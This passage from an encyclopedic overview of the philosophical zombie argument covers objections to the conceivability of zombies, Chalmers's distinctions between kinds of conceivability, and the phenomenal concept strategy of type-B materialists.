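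A type-C materialist also finds a deep gap at present, but expects it to close. In the 1996 book, Chalmers discusses an early relative of this view, that human minds are too limited to see the contradiction in zombies, just as some mathematical truths may be too hard for us to prove. He replies that when a theorem is unproved we can't tell whether it is true, whereas we seem to conceive clearly of a world where the physical facts hold without consciousness. He concedes that any philosophical argument might fail because of our limitations, but wants an independent reason to think that this one does. The type-C position is harder to hold if, as Chalmers claims, physics implies only more structure and function. A cleverer Mary would then deduce more of both and still not know what red is like. To avoid this, the type-C materialist can hope for a physics that describes something besides structure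 and function, or say that experience will turn out to be structure and function, which type-A materialists already believe.

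## Whether zombies can be conceived

The first premise of the zombie argument is that "P and not Q" is conceivable. Conceivable here means that even perfect reasoning could not rule it out on its own. Critics have looked for a hidden fault in the idea of a zombie by examining the meaning of "conscious", what zombies would say about themselves, and how we know about our own experiences.

### Defining experience by what it does

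Analytic functionalists hold that words for experiences are defined by causes and effects. Katalin Balog (1999), in *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, gives a deliberately crude example in which "pain" means an internal state that harmful stimuli produce and that typically causes aversive behaviour. When a zombie stubs its toe, it has such a state in its brain, which makes it hop and curse. The zombie is therefore in pain by this definition, and the idea of a zombie without pain is contradictory, like the idea of a married bachelor.

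A functional definition of pain makes zombies inconceivable only if it gives the meaning of the word "pain". A functionalist might instead say that scientists will discover that pain is a functional state, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. Zombies would then be impossible but still conceivable, which is the type-B position. Balog finds functional definitions implausible as accounts of meaning, because when she thinks that she is in pain, she is not thinking about how she is behaving.

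The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any good argument for functionalism would also be an argument against zombies, but a critic who just assumes functionalism begs the question. Chalmers says that direct arguments for the type-A view are surprisingly hard to find and that many assume their conclusion. Georges Rey, for example, argued that we have no reason to believe in qualia, the felt qualities of experience, because we can explain behaviour without them, but this follows only if behaviour is all that needs explaining.

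Another argument holds that experiences represent things in the world, and that since scientists can perhaps explain representation in functional terms, they can perhaps explain experience in the same way. Chalmers replies that this argument uses "represent" in two senses. In one sense, a system represents a tree if it responds to the tree appropriately. A functional account can explain this, but zombies also represent trees in this sense. In the other sense, a system represents a tree if it has a conscious experience as of a tree, and a functional account leaves out that experience, which is what is in dispute.

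Chalmers is more impressed by an argument from our beliefs about consciousness, which illusionists have since developed. Suppose neuroscientists could fully explain why people believe they have experiences over and above any brain function, without mentioning such experiences. We might then seem to have no reason to think the belief true. Chalmers accepts that such an explanation might remove the reasons we get from observing other people, but he thinks each of us would still have a reason from our own case. A type-A materialist can answer that this first-person conviction is one of the beliefs the neuroscientists have explained. Chalmers says the debate usually comes down to intuition at this point.

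### Dennett's zimboes

Daniel Dennett tried to weaken the intuition that zombies are conceivable. *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (Dennett 1995) replied to an essay on zombies by Todd Moody and a commentary on it by Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger. Dennett claimed that philosophers who think they can conceive of zombies "invariably underestimate the task of conception" and imagine something that violates their own definition. Flanagan and Polger, for example, had called it extremely implausible that zombies would develop words for mental states. But zombies by definition behave exactly as we do, so they are just as likely as we are to develop such words.

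In his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett introduced the "zimbo", a zombie with informational states about its own states, such as beliefs about its beliefs. (Readers who doubt that zombies have beliefs can substitute whatever plays that role in them.) A zombie that behaves like us has to be a zimbo. If it were asked what it was like to answer a question, and then what it is like to think about that, it could not answer as we do without keeping track of its own states. A zimbo thinks it is conscious and wonders why its pains have to hurt.

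Dennett argues that people who think they are picturing the difference between a zombie and a person may be picturing the difference between a simple zombie and a zimbo. He tested a tempting idea on his students: zombies would pull their hands off a hot stove, but memories of pain would not upset them and they would have few sexual fantasies. That might be true of a simple zombie, which he suspects a moth is, but it is false of a zimbo. He thinks there is no difference beyond the one between simple zombies and zimboes, and that explaining the talents of zimboes answers every real question about consciousness.

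Dennett compared removing consciousness while leaving all cognitive systems intact to removing health while leaving all bodily functions and powers intact. He argued that anyone who thinks they can imagine removing health in this way must be picturing it as a separate module in the body. He challenged defenders of zombies to show that conscious beings differ from zombies without underestimating what zombies can do, and asked them to check that their reasoning did not equally separate zimboes from simpler zombies. Until someone did this, he would keep comparing zombies to "epiphenomenal gremlins".

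The zombie twin in *The Conscious Mind*, published a year later, avoids the mistakes that Dennett found, since it reports on its inner states just as Chalmers does. Chalmers's reply about life also applies to the comparison with health. Once a doctor has accounted for all of a patient's bodily functions and powers, nobody thinks that the patient's health is still unexplained, but most people do think that an account of what pain does leaves out how it feels. Dennett is right that a vague picture of something dull and mechanical is no evidence that zombies are conceivable, but it does not follow that a carefully imagined zombie is incoherent. He admits that he cannot prove a priori that philosophers would give up the idea of zombies if they stopped misimagining them.

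### What zombies say about themselves

A zimbo will say "I am conscious". Thomas (1996), in *Zombie Killer*, argues that every way of interpreting this statement raises problems for a defender of zombies.

A zombie that systematically lied about consciousness would need machinery that an honest human being does not have, so the two would not be duplicates. The zombie also would not know when to lie. Someone can tell the story of Mary without using "consciousness" or "experience", only words such as "see", "red" and "know", which the zombie uses truthfully every day, so it would have no sign that the conversation had turned to consciousness.

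It is hard to see how a zombie could be honestly mistaken about being conscious. People who make mistakes have usually reasoned badly or missed something, and the zombie's cognitive performance is exactly as good as ours. Thomas adds that if a zombie can make this mistake, we cannot rule out that we are making it too.

The zombie might instead be telling the truth, if its words differ slightly in meaning from ours. When it says it has "thoughts", it would mean "zombie thoughts", which it does have. Thomas doubts that this works for qualia, because zombies are supposed to have no counterpart to them.

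The last option is that the zombie's words mean nothing, but this lack of meaning would be hard to confine to its talk of consciousness. "I have a jabberwock in my pocket" is false rather than meaningless, even though there are no jabberwocks, and "I believe I have qualia" ought to be true when a zombie says it. Thomas thinks the philosopher John Searle could consistently hold that nothing a zombie says means anything, since Searle ties meaning closely to consciousness. But Thomas finds this very hard to believe of a creature that always says the appropriate thing.

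Chalmers calls the general puzzle the paradox of phenomenal judgment. He agrees that it is strange for zombies to make the same claims as we do and even, in a functional sense, the same judgments, but he notes that many strange things happen in other possible worlds. His reply fits best with the view that the zombie is mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that we are acquainted with our experiences and that this acquaintance justifies our claims about them. A zombie has no experiences to be acquainted with, so its claims are unjustified. If so, the zombie's error does not imply that we might be wrong too, because we have evidence that it lacks. A mistake also need not involve bad reasoning, since someone who sees a perfect hologram of a vase may reason faultlessly and still wrongly believe that a vase is there.

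This answers the charge of incoherence but raises another problem. The zombie's brain produces its judgment without experience, and our brains are physically the same. If experience does nothing to produce our judgments either, it is not obvious how it can justify them. Chalmers thinks that merely having the experience is enough. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and Robert Kirk's later argument depends on the same difficulty.

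### Whether experience would have to be idle

John Perry argued in a 2001 book that the zombie argument tacitly assumes epiphenomenalism. If the taste of chocolate is part of what makes someone reach for another piece, a creature without the taste should behave differently. Perry concluded that zombies are possible only if epiphenomenalism is true, and that nobody would believe they are possible without first believing it.

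Chalmers (2004), in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, replies that the argument does not assume that zombies are possible but derives this from two premises, that zombies are conceivable and that what is conceivable is possible. Among opponents of epiphenomenalism, Ned Block, Christopher Hill, Joseph Levine and Brian Loar accept the first premise, while David Lewis, Frank Jackson in his later work and the dualist Richard Swinburne accept the second. Few if any of them accept both, but it would be odd for so many opponents of epiphenomenalism to accept a premise that assumed it.

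Even the possibility of zombies does not imply epiphenomenalism. Interactionists are dualists who think that non-physical experiences affect the brain. Chalmers suggests that they can accept a physically identical world where the brain events that experiences cause in our world have either no cause or a different one. Sepetyi gives examples of each. An all-powerful demon might keep a copy of our world running one minute behind ours, correcting every physical deviation as soon as it appears. Or a long series of quantum flukes might move every particle just as conscious minds move them here. He considers this vastly less likely than a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard, but not impossible.

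An interactionist may still find such worlds too contrived and deny that zombies are possible. Andrew Bailey noticed that this does not help the physicalist. If some physical events have non-physical causes, physicalism is false. If none do, the interactionist's reason for rejecting zombies no longer applies, and the physicalist must still answer the zombie argument.

### Kirk against his own creation

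Kirk, who had argued for the possibility of zombies in 1974, accepts that someone can believe in it without being an epiphenomenalist about our world. He argues instead that if zombies are conceivable, epiphenomenalism is conceivable too, and that it is not. In its fullest form, the argument concerns a world that meets five conditions:

1. Every physical effect has a physical cause.
2. People are conscious because they have certain non-physical properties, which Kirk calls "e-qualia".
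3. Physical processes cause e-qualia, which have no physical effects.
4. People consist of nothing but working bodies and e-qualia.
5. People can notice, think about and compare their e-qualia.

Kirk claims that the fifth condition contradicts the others. E-qualia have no physical effects, and he argues that they do not affect one another either, because physical processes already cause every one of them. But noticing or comparing things requires storing and retrieving information, which takes a series of causes and effects. E-qualia cannot do this, so the body must. The body's processing would then have to be about the e-qualia, and Kirk sees nothing that could make it so, because the only connection between the two is that brain processes cause the e-qualia and match them feature by feature.

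To show that this is not enough, Kirk imagines a zombie twin of himself called Zob. One day the laws of nature in Zob's world change, and the visual processes in his brain start to produce moving coloured pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match his brain processes exactly, and if Kirk could see them, they would look like a record of his own visual experience. Zob never looks at his soles, so none of his thoughts are about the pictures. E-qualia would also be caused by his brain processes and match them, but he could not discover e-qualia even by looking. Giving Zob e-qualia would therefore not enable anyone to think about them.

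Kirk then has to show that whoever finds zombies conceivable must also find this world conceivable. He starts with a purely physical zombie world and adds whatever the dualist thinks makes us conscious, but gives it no power to affect bodies. The inhabitants now match us physically and in what their experiences are like. We can notice our experiences, so it should be conceivable that they can notice theirs. This world then meets all five conditions, so if the conditions contradict each other, the idea of a zombie is contradictory too.

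One of the two main faults Sepetyi finds in Kirk's argument is its assumption that noticing and thinking are physical processes, which a dualist need not accept. The dualist can say that conscious thought is part of what zombies lack. She can then add to the zombie world something like Descartes's soul, in which experiences cause thoughts about experiences but nothing affects the body. The people in this world can notice their experiences without contradiction.

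The other fault concerns dualists who think that noticing is physical but that experiences affect the brain. If they add consciousness with its usual powers, it has physical effects, even if purely physical causes would have produced the same effects anyway, so the third condition fails. If they add it without those powers, they can deny the fifth condition. The inhabitants have brain states just like ours, but these do not count as noticing experiences, because experiences played no part in causing them. Sepetyi supports this with a case in which atoms form an exact duplicate of him by chance. He remembers a toothache he had yesterday. His duplicate is in a state that is physically the same and feels the same, but it is not a memory of that toothache, because the toothache did not cause it.

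Kirk replied to this kind of objection in 2008 that having an experience is, in part, being in contact with it, so nobody could have experiences without being able to notice them. Sepetyi answers that this contact is then not causal. An experience and the awareness of it would go together like the sides and angles of a polygon. E-qualia's lack of effects would no longer prevent anyone from being aware of them, so the first half of Kirk's argument would fail. Sepetyi admits that this covers only awareness of present experience, since remembering a past experience requires a causal link.

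Kirk's argument remains a serious problem for someone who holds both that all thinking is physical and that experience affects nothing. This person believes that our world meets the five conditions, so he or she has to show that the conditions are consistent. Howard Robinson suggests that a thought can be about an experience because the same brain process causes both, but Sepetyi doubts this. Sepetyi also thinks that Chalmers seemed to assume in 1996 that thinking is physical, but rejected that view a year later.

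### Imagining an absence

Some critics accept that nobody can find a contradiction in the idea of zombies but deny that anyone can positively imagine them. Imagining a zombie's physical processes is not enough, because conscious people have the same processes, and a zombie has no experience to imagine in addition. The philosopher Eric Marcus argued in 2004 that imagining a zombie would require imagining a complete absence of experience from the inside, which he considered impossible. He thought that people who claim to have imagined a zombie had only imagined a body without imagining its experiences. That is different from imagining a body that has no experiences, just as picturing a house without picturing its cellar is different from picturing a house with no cellar.

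Chalmers replies that we can easily imagine absences, such as a world without angels or a world that contains only a single particle. Torin Alter (2007), in *Imagining subjective absence*, objects that Marcus assumes that one can imagine an absence only against a background of something present. Casey Woodling (2014), in *Imagining Zombies*, agrees that Marcus's argument fails but thinks that Alter identifies the wrong assumption. According to Woodling, Marcus relies on the principle that one must take the first-person point of view to imagine the presence or absence of a subjective property. This principle is too strict, because people can suppose that a stone feels no pain without trying to imagine being the stone.

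The zombie argument could still work even if Marcus were right. Chalmers can weaken the first premise to the claim that no a priori reasoning rules out zombies. He would then need a stronger principle to get from conceivability to possibility.

### Waiting for better physics

Type-C materialists expect zombies to stop seeming conceivable. Thomas Nagel suggested we may be like the early Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. Robert Van Gulick thinks the zombie argument begs the question, because a good explanation of consciousness would make zombies inconceivable, and nobody can be sure that we will not find one.

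Chalmers argues that further physics of the usual kind could not do this, because it would still imply only facts about structure and dynamics. Physicists describe how particles, fields and waves are arranged in space and time. They define properties such as mass and charge by mathematical spaces of possible states and the effects of those states on one another. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new laws for how those structures change. Chalmers expects future theories to do the same, because physicists propose new properties to explain phenomena already described in terms of structure and dynamics.

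Chalmers discusses two ways physics might go further. Physicists might treat consciousness as fundamental, as some interpreters of quantum mechanics do, but this would abandon physicalism as most people understand it. Or a complete physics might describe the hidden nature of matter, as Russellian monists propose. A type-C materialist could also point out that experiences have their own structure; for example, orange looks more like red than like green. Chalmers replies that these are similarities in how things look, and that one could know every spatial or mathematical structure without knowing about them.

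Type-A materialists reject this contrast between structure and experience, and Alexander Carruth rejects it for a different reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In a 2016 paper, he drew on the view that a thing's dispositions are identical with its qualities. If this is right, a duplicate with all our dispositions must also have all our qualities, including the felt ones. Henry Taylor objected in 2017 that the argument wrongly confines the physical to dispositions. Even if Carruth's view of properties is true, it may not be knowable a priori, in which case zombies might be impossible but still conceivable.

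Bailey raised the more general worry that human beings, who are not ideal reasoners, may be unable to know what an ideal reasoner would find conceivable. Chalmers answers that we already know some such things. No ideal reasoner could conceive that 0 = 1, and none could work out by pure thought that there is a table in this room. Although these cases are easy and P is far too long for anyone to read, his argument relies on what kind of description P is, which people can judge without knowing the details.

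### Replacing the zombie with an invert

Several of these objections depend on zombies having no experience at all, but the argument against physicalism needs only a physical duplicate who sees a slightly different shade. Chalmers adds that the difference need only last a moment and affect one point in the background of the visual field.

This duplicate is conscious and says so truthfully, so Thomas's dilemma does not arise. Marcus's objection does not apply either, because there is an experience to imagine. Perry's charge also loses its force, because neither the old shade nor the new one has to be without effects. If experiences affect behaviour, the new shade could have the same effects in the duplicate's world as the old one has in ours. For the same reason, Kirk could not start his argument from the duplicate's world. He needs a world where experience plays no part in what happens.

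The type-C reply and Carruth's argument apply to inverts as well as zombies, and the asymmetries of human colour vision are a further difficulty that applies only to inverts. The analytic functionalist can also object to inverts, but she has to define every shade of every colour by its causal role, as well as defining "conscious". Otherwise the physical facts don't determine which shade somebody sees.

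## Kinds of conceivability, and which kind implies possibility: 2002

Even if zombies, or at least inverts, are conceivable, the zombie argument still has to show that they are possible. Many philosophers think unproved theorems and the case of water discredit the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible. Chalmers replied in 2002 that "conceivable" has several meanings and that these counterexamples work against only some of them. He distinguished conceivability at first sight from ideal conceivability, negative from positive, and primary from secondary, and he looked for a combination with no clear counterexample.

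Chalmers defined each kind of conceivability by what thinkers can know or imagine. These definitions involve possibility only indirectly, for instance through what some possible thinker could work out. If "conceivable" meant "correctly judged to be possible", the principle that conceivability implies possibility would be true but useless, since nobody could tell what is conceivable without first knowing what is possible.

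### At first sight or on ideal reflection

Chalmers calls a statement "prima facie" conceivable if a person who has given it some thought cannot rule it out by reasoning alone, and "ideally" conceivable if even perfect reasoning could not rule it out. "2 + 2 = 5" is not conceivable in either sense. "There is a flying pig" is prima facie conceivable and almost certainly ideally conceivable too.

In mathematics, something can be conceivable at first sight without being ideally conceivable. The Riemann hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. For more than a century nobody could prove it, so nobody could rule out that it was false. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, proved it. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof consists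 of about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The hypothesis's falsity had been conceivable at first sight, but it was never ideally conceivable.

Goldbach's conjecture is still unproved. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) still treated it as a conjecture in December 2026. Philosophers often use it as a counterexample to the claim that conceivability implies possibility, because the conjecture and its negation both seem conceivable although one of them is impossible. But they are both conceivable only at first sight. If the conjecture can be settled a priori, only one of them is ideally conceivable, and the example does not affect the principle that ideal conceivability implies possibility.

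On Chalmers's definition, a statement is ideally conceivable if some possible thinker could find it conceivable, with a justification that no better reasoning would defeat. This doesn't require a single ideal reasoner, which might not be possible, since every possible reasoner might be inferior to some other. Chalmers doesn't say exactly what makes reasoning better, but he points out that the notion of a priori knowledge involves a similar idealisation. A theorem can be a priori even if its proof is too long for any human to follow.

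### Failing to rule out or imagining

A statement is negatively conceivable if one cannot rule it out a priori, and positively conceivable if one can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. Before November 2026, the falsity of the Riemann hypothesis was negatively conceivable at first sight, but nobody could imagine a situation in which the hypothesis was false. Imagining that experts announce a counterexample would not count as imagining such a situation, and the same is true of Fermat's last theorem.

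People can imagine something in this sense without forming a mental picture of it. They can imagine an invisible being that leaves no trace, for example, and a zombie and its conscious twin would look the same in any picture. But imagining something takes more than supposing that it is true. Someone who imagines Germany winning the Second World War might think of German armies winning certain battles and going on to overwhelm the Allied forces in Europe. On reflection, she recognises this as a situation in which Germany won. People can also suppose that a complicated unproved theorem is false, but they have no details like these battles to imagine.

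A situation can also seem positively conceivable at first but turn out to be contradictory. In a puzzle about infinitely many grim reapers, the first will kill you at 1 pm if you are still alive then, the second at 12:30, the third at 12:15, and so on, ever closer to noon. Nothing else can kill you. Each reaper seems easy to imagine, and so does the whole group. But you cannot be alive at any time after noon, because some reaper would already have killed you. Nor can any reaper have killed you, because you would first have had to survive the next one in the series, who strikes sooner. A statement is ideally positively conceivable only if one can fill in every missing detail of the imagined situation without contradiction and the statement is still true in that situation.

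A little reflection reveals the problem with the reapers, so Chalmers adds an intermediate standard, "secunda facie" conceivability, for what still seems conceivable after careful examination. He finds very few cases where something is positively conceivable by this standard but not ideally. His best example is the German logician Gottlob Frege's assumptions about sets. Frege had good reasons for them and had thought about them at length before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

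### As actual or as counterfactual

A statement is primarily conceivable if one can conceive that it is actually true, and secondarily conceivable if one can conceive that it might have been true. "Hesperus" is a name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are in fact the planet Venus. "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" is primarily conceivable because one can conceive that the bodies seen in the evening and the morning are actually two different objects. It is not secondarily conceivable because both names actually refer to Venus, and Venus would not have been distinct from itself even if two different bodies had appeared in the evening and the morning.

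"Water is not H2O" is likewise primarily but not secondarily conceivable, and primarily but not secondarily possible. It is therefore a counterexample to the inference from primary conceivability to secondary possibility, but not to the inference to primary possibility. Chalmers argues that all of Kripke's standard examples follow this pattern.

Secondary conceivability may also imply secondary possibility, but this would not help the zombie argument, just as it did not help Descartes's, because what is secondarily conceivable often depends on empirical facts. A physicalist could say that zombies are not secondarily conceivable because experiences are identical to physical states, and nobody could refute her by reflection alone. Chalmers instead uses primary conceivability because it can be assessed by a priori reasoning, although it supports only a conclusion about primary possibility.

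The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used a different notion of conceivability in an objection to the zombie argument. For all we can tell a priori, he argued, property dualism may be true, and if it is, zombies are possible. It is therefore conceivable that zombies are possible. But physicalism may still be true, in which case they are impossible. Chalmers agrees but says his premise was instead that we can conceive of zombies in the actual world. We each know from experience that we are conscious ourselves, but nobody can rule out by reasoning alone that P is true and someone else is a zombie.

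### Two forms of the principle

The principle that survives these distinctions, CP, says that whatever is ideally and primarily conceivable is primarily possible. It has two forms:

- **CP+**: if a statement is ideally, primarily and positively conceivable, it is primarily possible.
- **CP−**: if a statement is ideally, primarily and negatively conceivable, it is primarily possible.

CP− is at least as strong as CP+ because it covers every statement that CP+ covers. If someone can coherently imagine a situation in which a statement is true, reasoning cannot rule that statement out, so whatever is positively conceivable is also negatively conceivable. CP− covers more statements than CP+ if there are some that no reasoning can rule out but that nobody can coherently imagine to be true.

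Suppose, for example, that Goldbach's conjecture is true but even perfect reasoning could not establish it. Its negation would then be negatively conceivable but impossible, so CP− would be false. CP+ would be unaffected, because nobody could coherently imagine a situation in which the conjecture was false. Chalmers doubts that there are unknowable truths of this kind. He regards our inability to check infinitely many numbers as the sort of human limitation that an ideal reasoner would not have.

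Another statement that might fall into the gap is "the world has features that nobody could conceive of". It is hard to rule out, but nobody could imagine a situation that would make it true. If such features are possible, the statement does not refute CP−. In 2002, Chalmers considered CP+ almost certainly true and CP− very likely true.

The zombie argument can use either CP+ or CP−. With CP+, its first premise must be that people can coherently imagine zombies, which Eric Marcus denied they can do. With CP−, the premise need only be that no reasoning can rule out "P and not Q", a claim that Mary's case also supports.

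### What imperfect reasoners can know

Andrew Bailey worries that human beings may be unable to tell what is ideally conceivable. This worry applies to both forms, since both concern ideal conceivability. Chalmers's examples show that we can sometimes tell, but they are much simpler than a zombie world. Nobody can imagine all of P. As in most philosophical thought experiments, people imagine a few important features and judge that someone could fill in the rest without changing the result.

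That judgment could be wrong. The long history of the Riemann hypothesis shows that failing to rule something out can be weak evidence that it is possible. But mathematicians had no positive conception of the hypothesis being false, whereas many people seem to have a positive conception of zombies, and even type-C materialists usually grant that this conception survives careful reflection. So by Chalmers's standards, zombies are secunda facie conceivable, which is very good evidence that they are primarily possible. The evidence is still fallible, as Frege's case shows. An imperfect reasoner can therefore have good reason to accept the first premise without being certain of it.

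Allen and Cumpa argue in *The Necessity of Conceivability* that conceivability can reliably determine what is possible only if it works necessarily. If it worked only contingently, even an ideal reasoner could go wrong, and the conceivability of zombies would not imply that they are possible. Allen and Cumpa think this requirement conflicts with Chalmers's assumption that properties have their causal powers contingently. But Chalmers defines ideal conceivability by what reasoning could in principle rule out, which does not depend on the causal powers of any particular mind. The objection would be serious if ideal conceivability were instead a mechanism in the reasoner's mind, which might have worked differently.

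### Scenarios and strong necessities

Chalmers introduces the notion of a scenario to explain what a counterexample to CP would involve. A scenario is a complete hypothesis about what the actual world is like that a priori reasoning cannot rule out. It is complete in that it leaves no question open. It already implies any claim that could be added to it without a priori reasoning being able to rule out the result.

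This definition does not mention metaphysical possibility. If a statement is conceivable, it follows almost trivially that it is true in some scenario. Even a type-B materialist can accept that there are zombie scenarios. CP adds that every scenario corresponds to a possible world, as the scenario with XYZ in our lakes corresponds to the XYZ world.

If CP is false, some scenarios correspond to no possible world, and there may be truths that are false in some scenario, and so cannot be known a priori, but whose primary intensions are true at every possible world. Chalmers calls these strong necessities. "God exists" might be one, if God exists necessarily but reasoning alone cannot establish it. "Water is H2O" is not one, because its primary intension is false at the XYZ world.

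CP− is equivalent to the claim that there are no strong necessities. Leaving aside vague statements that are neither true nor false, one can show this in two parts. If CP− is false, there is a strong necessity:

1. Some statement S is ideally negatively conceivable but not primarily possible.
2. No reasoning can rule S out, so "not S" is not a priori.
3. The primary intension of S is true at no world, so the primary intension of "not S" is true at every world.
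4. Our world is one of these, so "not S" is true, and it is a strong necessity.

Conversely, if there is a strong necessity N, CP− is false:

1. N is not a priori, so no reasoning can rule out "not N", which is therefore ideally negatively conceivable.
2. The primary intension of N is true at every world, so the primary intension of "not N" is true at none.
3. "Not N" is therefore conceivable but not primarily possible, which contradicts CP−.

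Any counterexample to CP+ also yields a strong necessity, because whatever is positively conceivable is negatively conceivable. But a strong necessity refutes CP+ only if its negation is positively conceivable, and the negation of an unknowable mathematical truth would not be.

### The type-B materialist's commitment

A type-B materialist grants that no reasoning can rule out "P and not Q", so she accepts that "if P then Q" is not a priori. As a physicalist, she must also say that "P and not Q" is secondarily impossible.

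She might treat "P and not Q" like "water is not H2O", as primarily possible but secondarily impossible. There would then be a possible world where the primary intensions of both P and "not Q" are true. According to Chalmers, if there is such a world, either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true. To avoid both conclusions, she has to deny that "P and not Q" is even primarily possible. The primary intension of "if P then Q" is then true at every world, and since the statement is not a priori, it is a strong necessity. If she also grants that zombies are positively conceivable, she has to reject CP+ as well as CP−.

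Kallestrup (2006), in *Physicalism, conceivability and strong necessities*, agrees that physicalists of this kind are committed to strong necessities connecting the physical with the mental, and that these do not fit Kripke's model. But he argues that Chalmers's own assumptions about meaning give us reason to believe in strong necessities within microphysics too. If he is right, type-B materialists do not have to treat consciousness as an exception. If he is wrong and there are no other examples, they have to explain why consciousness is the only one, and many look for the explanation in the concepts people use to think about their own experiences.

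## Phenomenal concepts as a physicalist explanation

A neuroscientist may think of pain as the firing of certain nerve cells. Someone who has just stubbed a toe thinks of pain in terms of what it is like, using what philosophers call a phenomenal concept. Many type-B materialists hold that these are two ways of thinking about one property. On this view, the gap between P and Q is between our concepts, not between two things in the world. Daniel Stoljar named this defence the phenomenal concept strategy, and its classic source is Brian Loar's 1990 paper "Phenomenal States".

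Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, explain how the strategy would account for why zombies are conceivable. They hold that phenomenal concepts are isolated, meaning that no a priori reasoning leads to them from physical or functional concepts. Someone describing her physical duplicate would use the same physical concepts that she uses to describe herself. Nothing in that description settles whether her phenomenal concepts apply to the duplicate, so she could always think that it might lack a feeling she has, even if that feeling were a physical state. Similarly, Mary has no phenomenal concept of seeing red until she leaves her room, and her new thoughts may then be about facts she already knew.

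Physicalists need to say more than that one thing can fall under two concepts, as water does. "Water" picks out H2O as the watery stuff, and being the watery stuff is a different property from being H2O. If "pain" likewise picked out a brain state by its painful feel, a dualist could ask whether that feel is physical, and the argument would start again. Type-B materialists therefore looked for a feature unique to phenomenal concepts.

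### Independent faculties

Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin developed a suggestion of Thomas Nagel's. They argued that people conceive of physical processes with one mental faculty and of experiences with another, and that the two work independently. Someone can therefore conceive of a fully working brain and also conceive that no experience is present. Hill and McLaughlin concluded that a sensation and the brain state that goes with it "would seem contingently connected even if they were necessarily one".

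In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, Chalmers grants that some explanation of this sort may be correct, but he objects that it explains only why zombies are conceivable. A type-B materialist also has to explain why they are still impossible. People probably use different mental processes to think about colour and about shape, which helps explain why they can conceive of red squares, but nobody infers from this that red squares might be impossible. Every judgment about what is possible presumably has a psychological explanation, and so does every mathematical belief. If having such an explanation made a judgment or belief unreliable, we could trust none of them.

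Kripke's treatment of heat does better because it identifies the real possibility that people misdescribe, and so shows how the identity can seem contingent and still be necessary. Chalmers finds nothing comparable in Hill and McLaughlin's account, where the necessity is an extra assumption. Hill and McLaughlin could reply that they only wanted to show that zombies would seem possible whether or not they were. But red squares would also seem possible whether or not they were, so Hill and McLaughlin still need a reason to distrust the appearance of possibility for zombies but not for red squares.

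### Concepts that recognise an experience

Loar tried to supply such a reason. He started from recognitional concepts, which people use when they identify something as "one of those" without relying on any theory. A hiker might learn to recognise a kind of cactus and also read about it in a botany book, without realising that it is the same kind. Livingston points out in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance* that someone can use a recognitional concept successfully without realising that a physical concept picks out the same type of thing.

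The hiker's concept still involves a second property, because it picks out the cactus by something like how it looks to her. Loar held that phenomenal concepts are an exception. When someone recognises a pain as "one of those", the painful feel by which she picks it out is the pain itself. Her phenomenal concept and a scientist's physical concept could then pick out the same property, each by means of that property, even though she couldn't tell this by reflection. "Pain is C-fibre firing" would be a strong necessity, and Loar would have explained how such a necessity is possible.

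Chalmers replies that the two parts of this account conflict. We expect the hiker's concept and the botanist's to pick out the same plant because the hiker's picks it out indirectly, by its look, and a plant with a certain look can turn out to have a certain biology. Loar's exception for phenomenal concepts removes this reason. Chalmers says that in every other case where two concepts are independent in thought and each picks out its referent directly, they refer to different things. Loar also has to assume that a physical property could have a certain feel necessarily, which is the kind of strong necessity he set out to explain.

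### Concepts that use an experience

On David Papineau's account, people think about an experience by having it or imagining it. In a 2002 book he compared phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. Just as a quotation contains the word it refers to, a phenomenal concept would have the form "the experience: ___", with an actual or imagined experience filling the blank.

Papineau later gave up this version in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*. One problem was that Mary, after leaving her room, can surely think "I am not now having or imagining that experience" and be right. If every use of the concept contained the experience or a copy of it, her thought would always be false.

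His revised account starts from how we think about things we perceive. Someone who sees a bird in her garden stores a sensory template, a pattern that becomes active again when she sees the bird later or imagines it. The template serves to collect information, and the kind of information she attaches to it helps determine what she is thinking about. If she expects the bird to be missing a claw next time, she is thinking about that particular bird. If she expects it to eat seeds, as others of its kind do, she may be thinking about the species. She can also attach a different kind of information to the same template, for instance that what she is encountering stops when she closes her eyes and goes fuzzy when she is tired. Then, Papineau says, she is thinking about her visual experience of the bird.

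On this view, thinking about an experience still ordinarily involves having a version of it. Mary has to see red before she can think about the experience in this way, because people acquire their templates from earlier experiences. Afterwards she can store the information in a non-sensory mental file, which is how she can think, and be right, that she is not having the experience.

Papineau uses this account to explain why physicalism seems false even to people who accept it. Suppose someone thinks "pain is nociceptive-specific neuronal activity", that is, activity in nerve cells that respond to harm. The first half of the thought involves a pain, or a faint imagined copy of one. The second half doesn't, so it seems to leave the pain out. But it can refer to pain without producing any, just as people can think about measles without getting measles.

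Papineau therefore thinks that Kripke misdescribed what needs explaining. Kripke asked why the identity of pain with a brain state seems contingent, as if it were true but might have been false. Papineau says that it simply seems false. Someone who thinks that Cicero and Tully were two different Romans will also think that one could have existed without the other. Her mistake is about the actual world, so we don't need to find a real possibility that she is misdescribing.

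Papineau also answers Chalmers's demand for an explanation of strong necessities. "Water" would have referred to XYZ if XYZ had filled the lakes, but "pain" seems to refer to pain however the world turns out. A dualist may infer that anyone who has the concept knows what pain essentially is, and so could know a priori that pain is a brain state if it were one. Papineau replies that "pain" is stable because the concept uses the experience it refers to, so it seems it could not have referred to anything else. People could have such a concept without knowing what the experience is made of.

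This goes further than Hill and McLaughlin, since it offers a reason why ignorance and a stable concept might go together here and nowhere else. But it doesn't show that the experience inside the concept is physical. If experiences were non-physical, concepts that used them would be just as stable. Chalmers, who is a dualist, also thinks that experiences form part of our phenomenal concepts.

### Chalmers's dilemma

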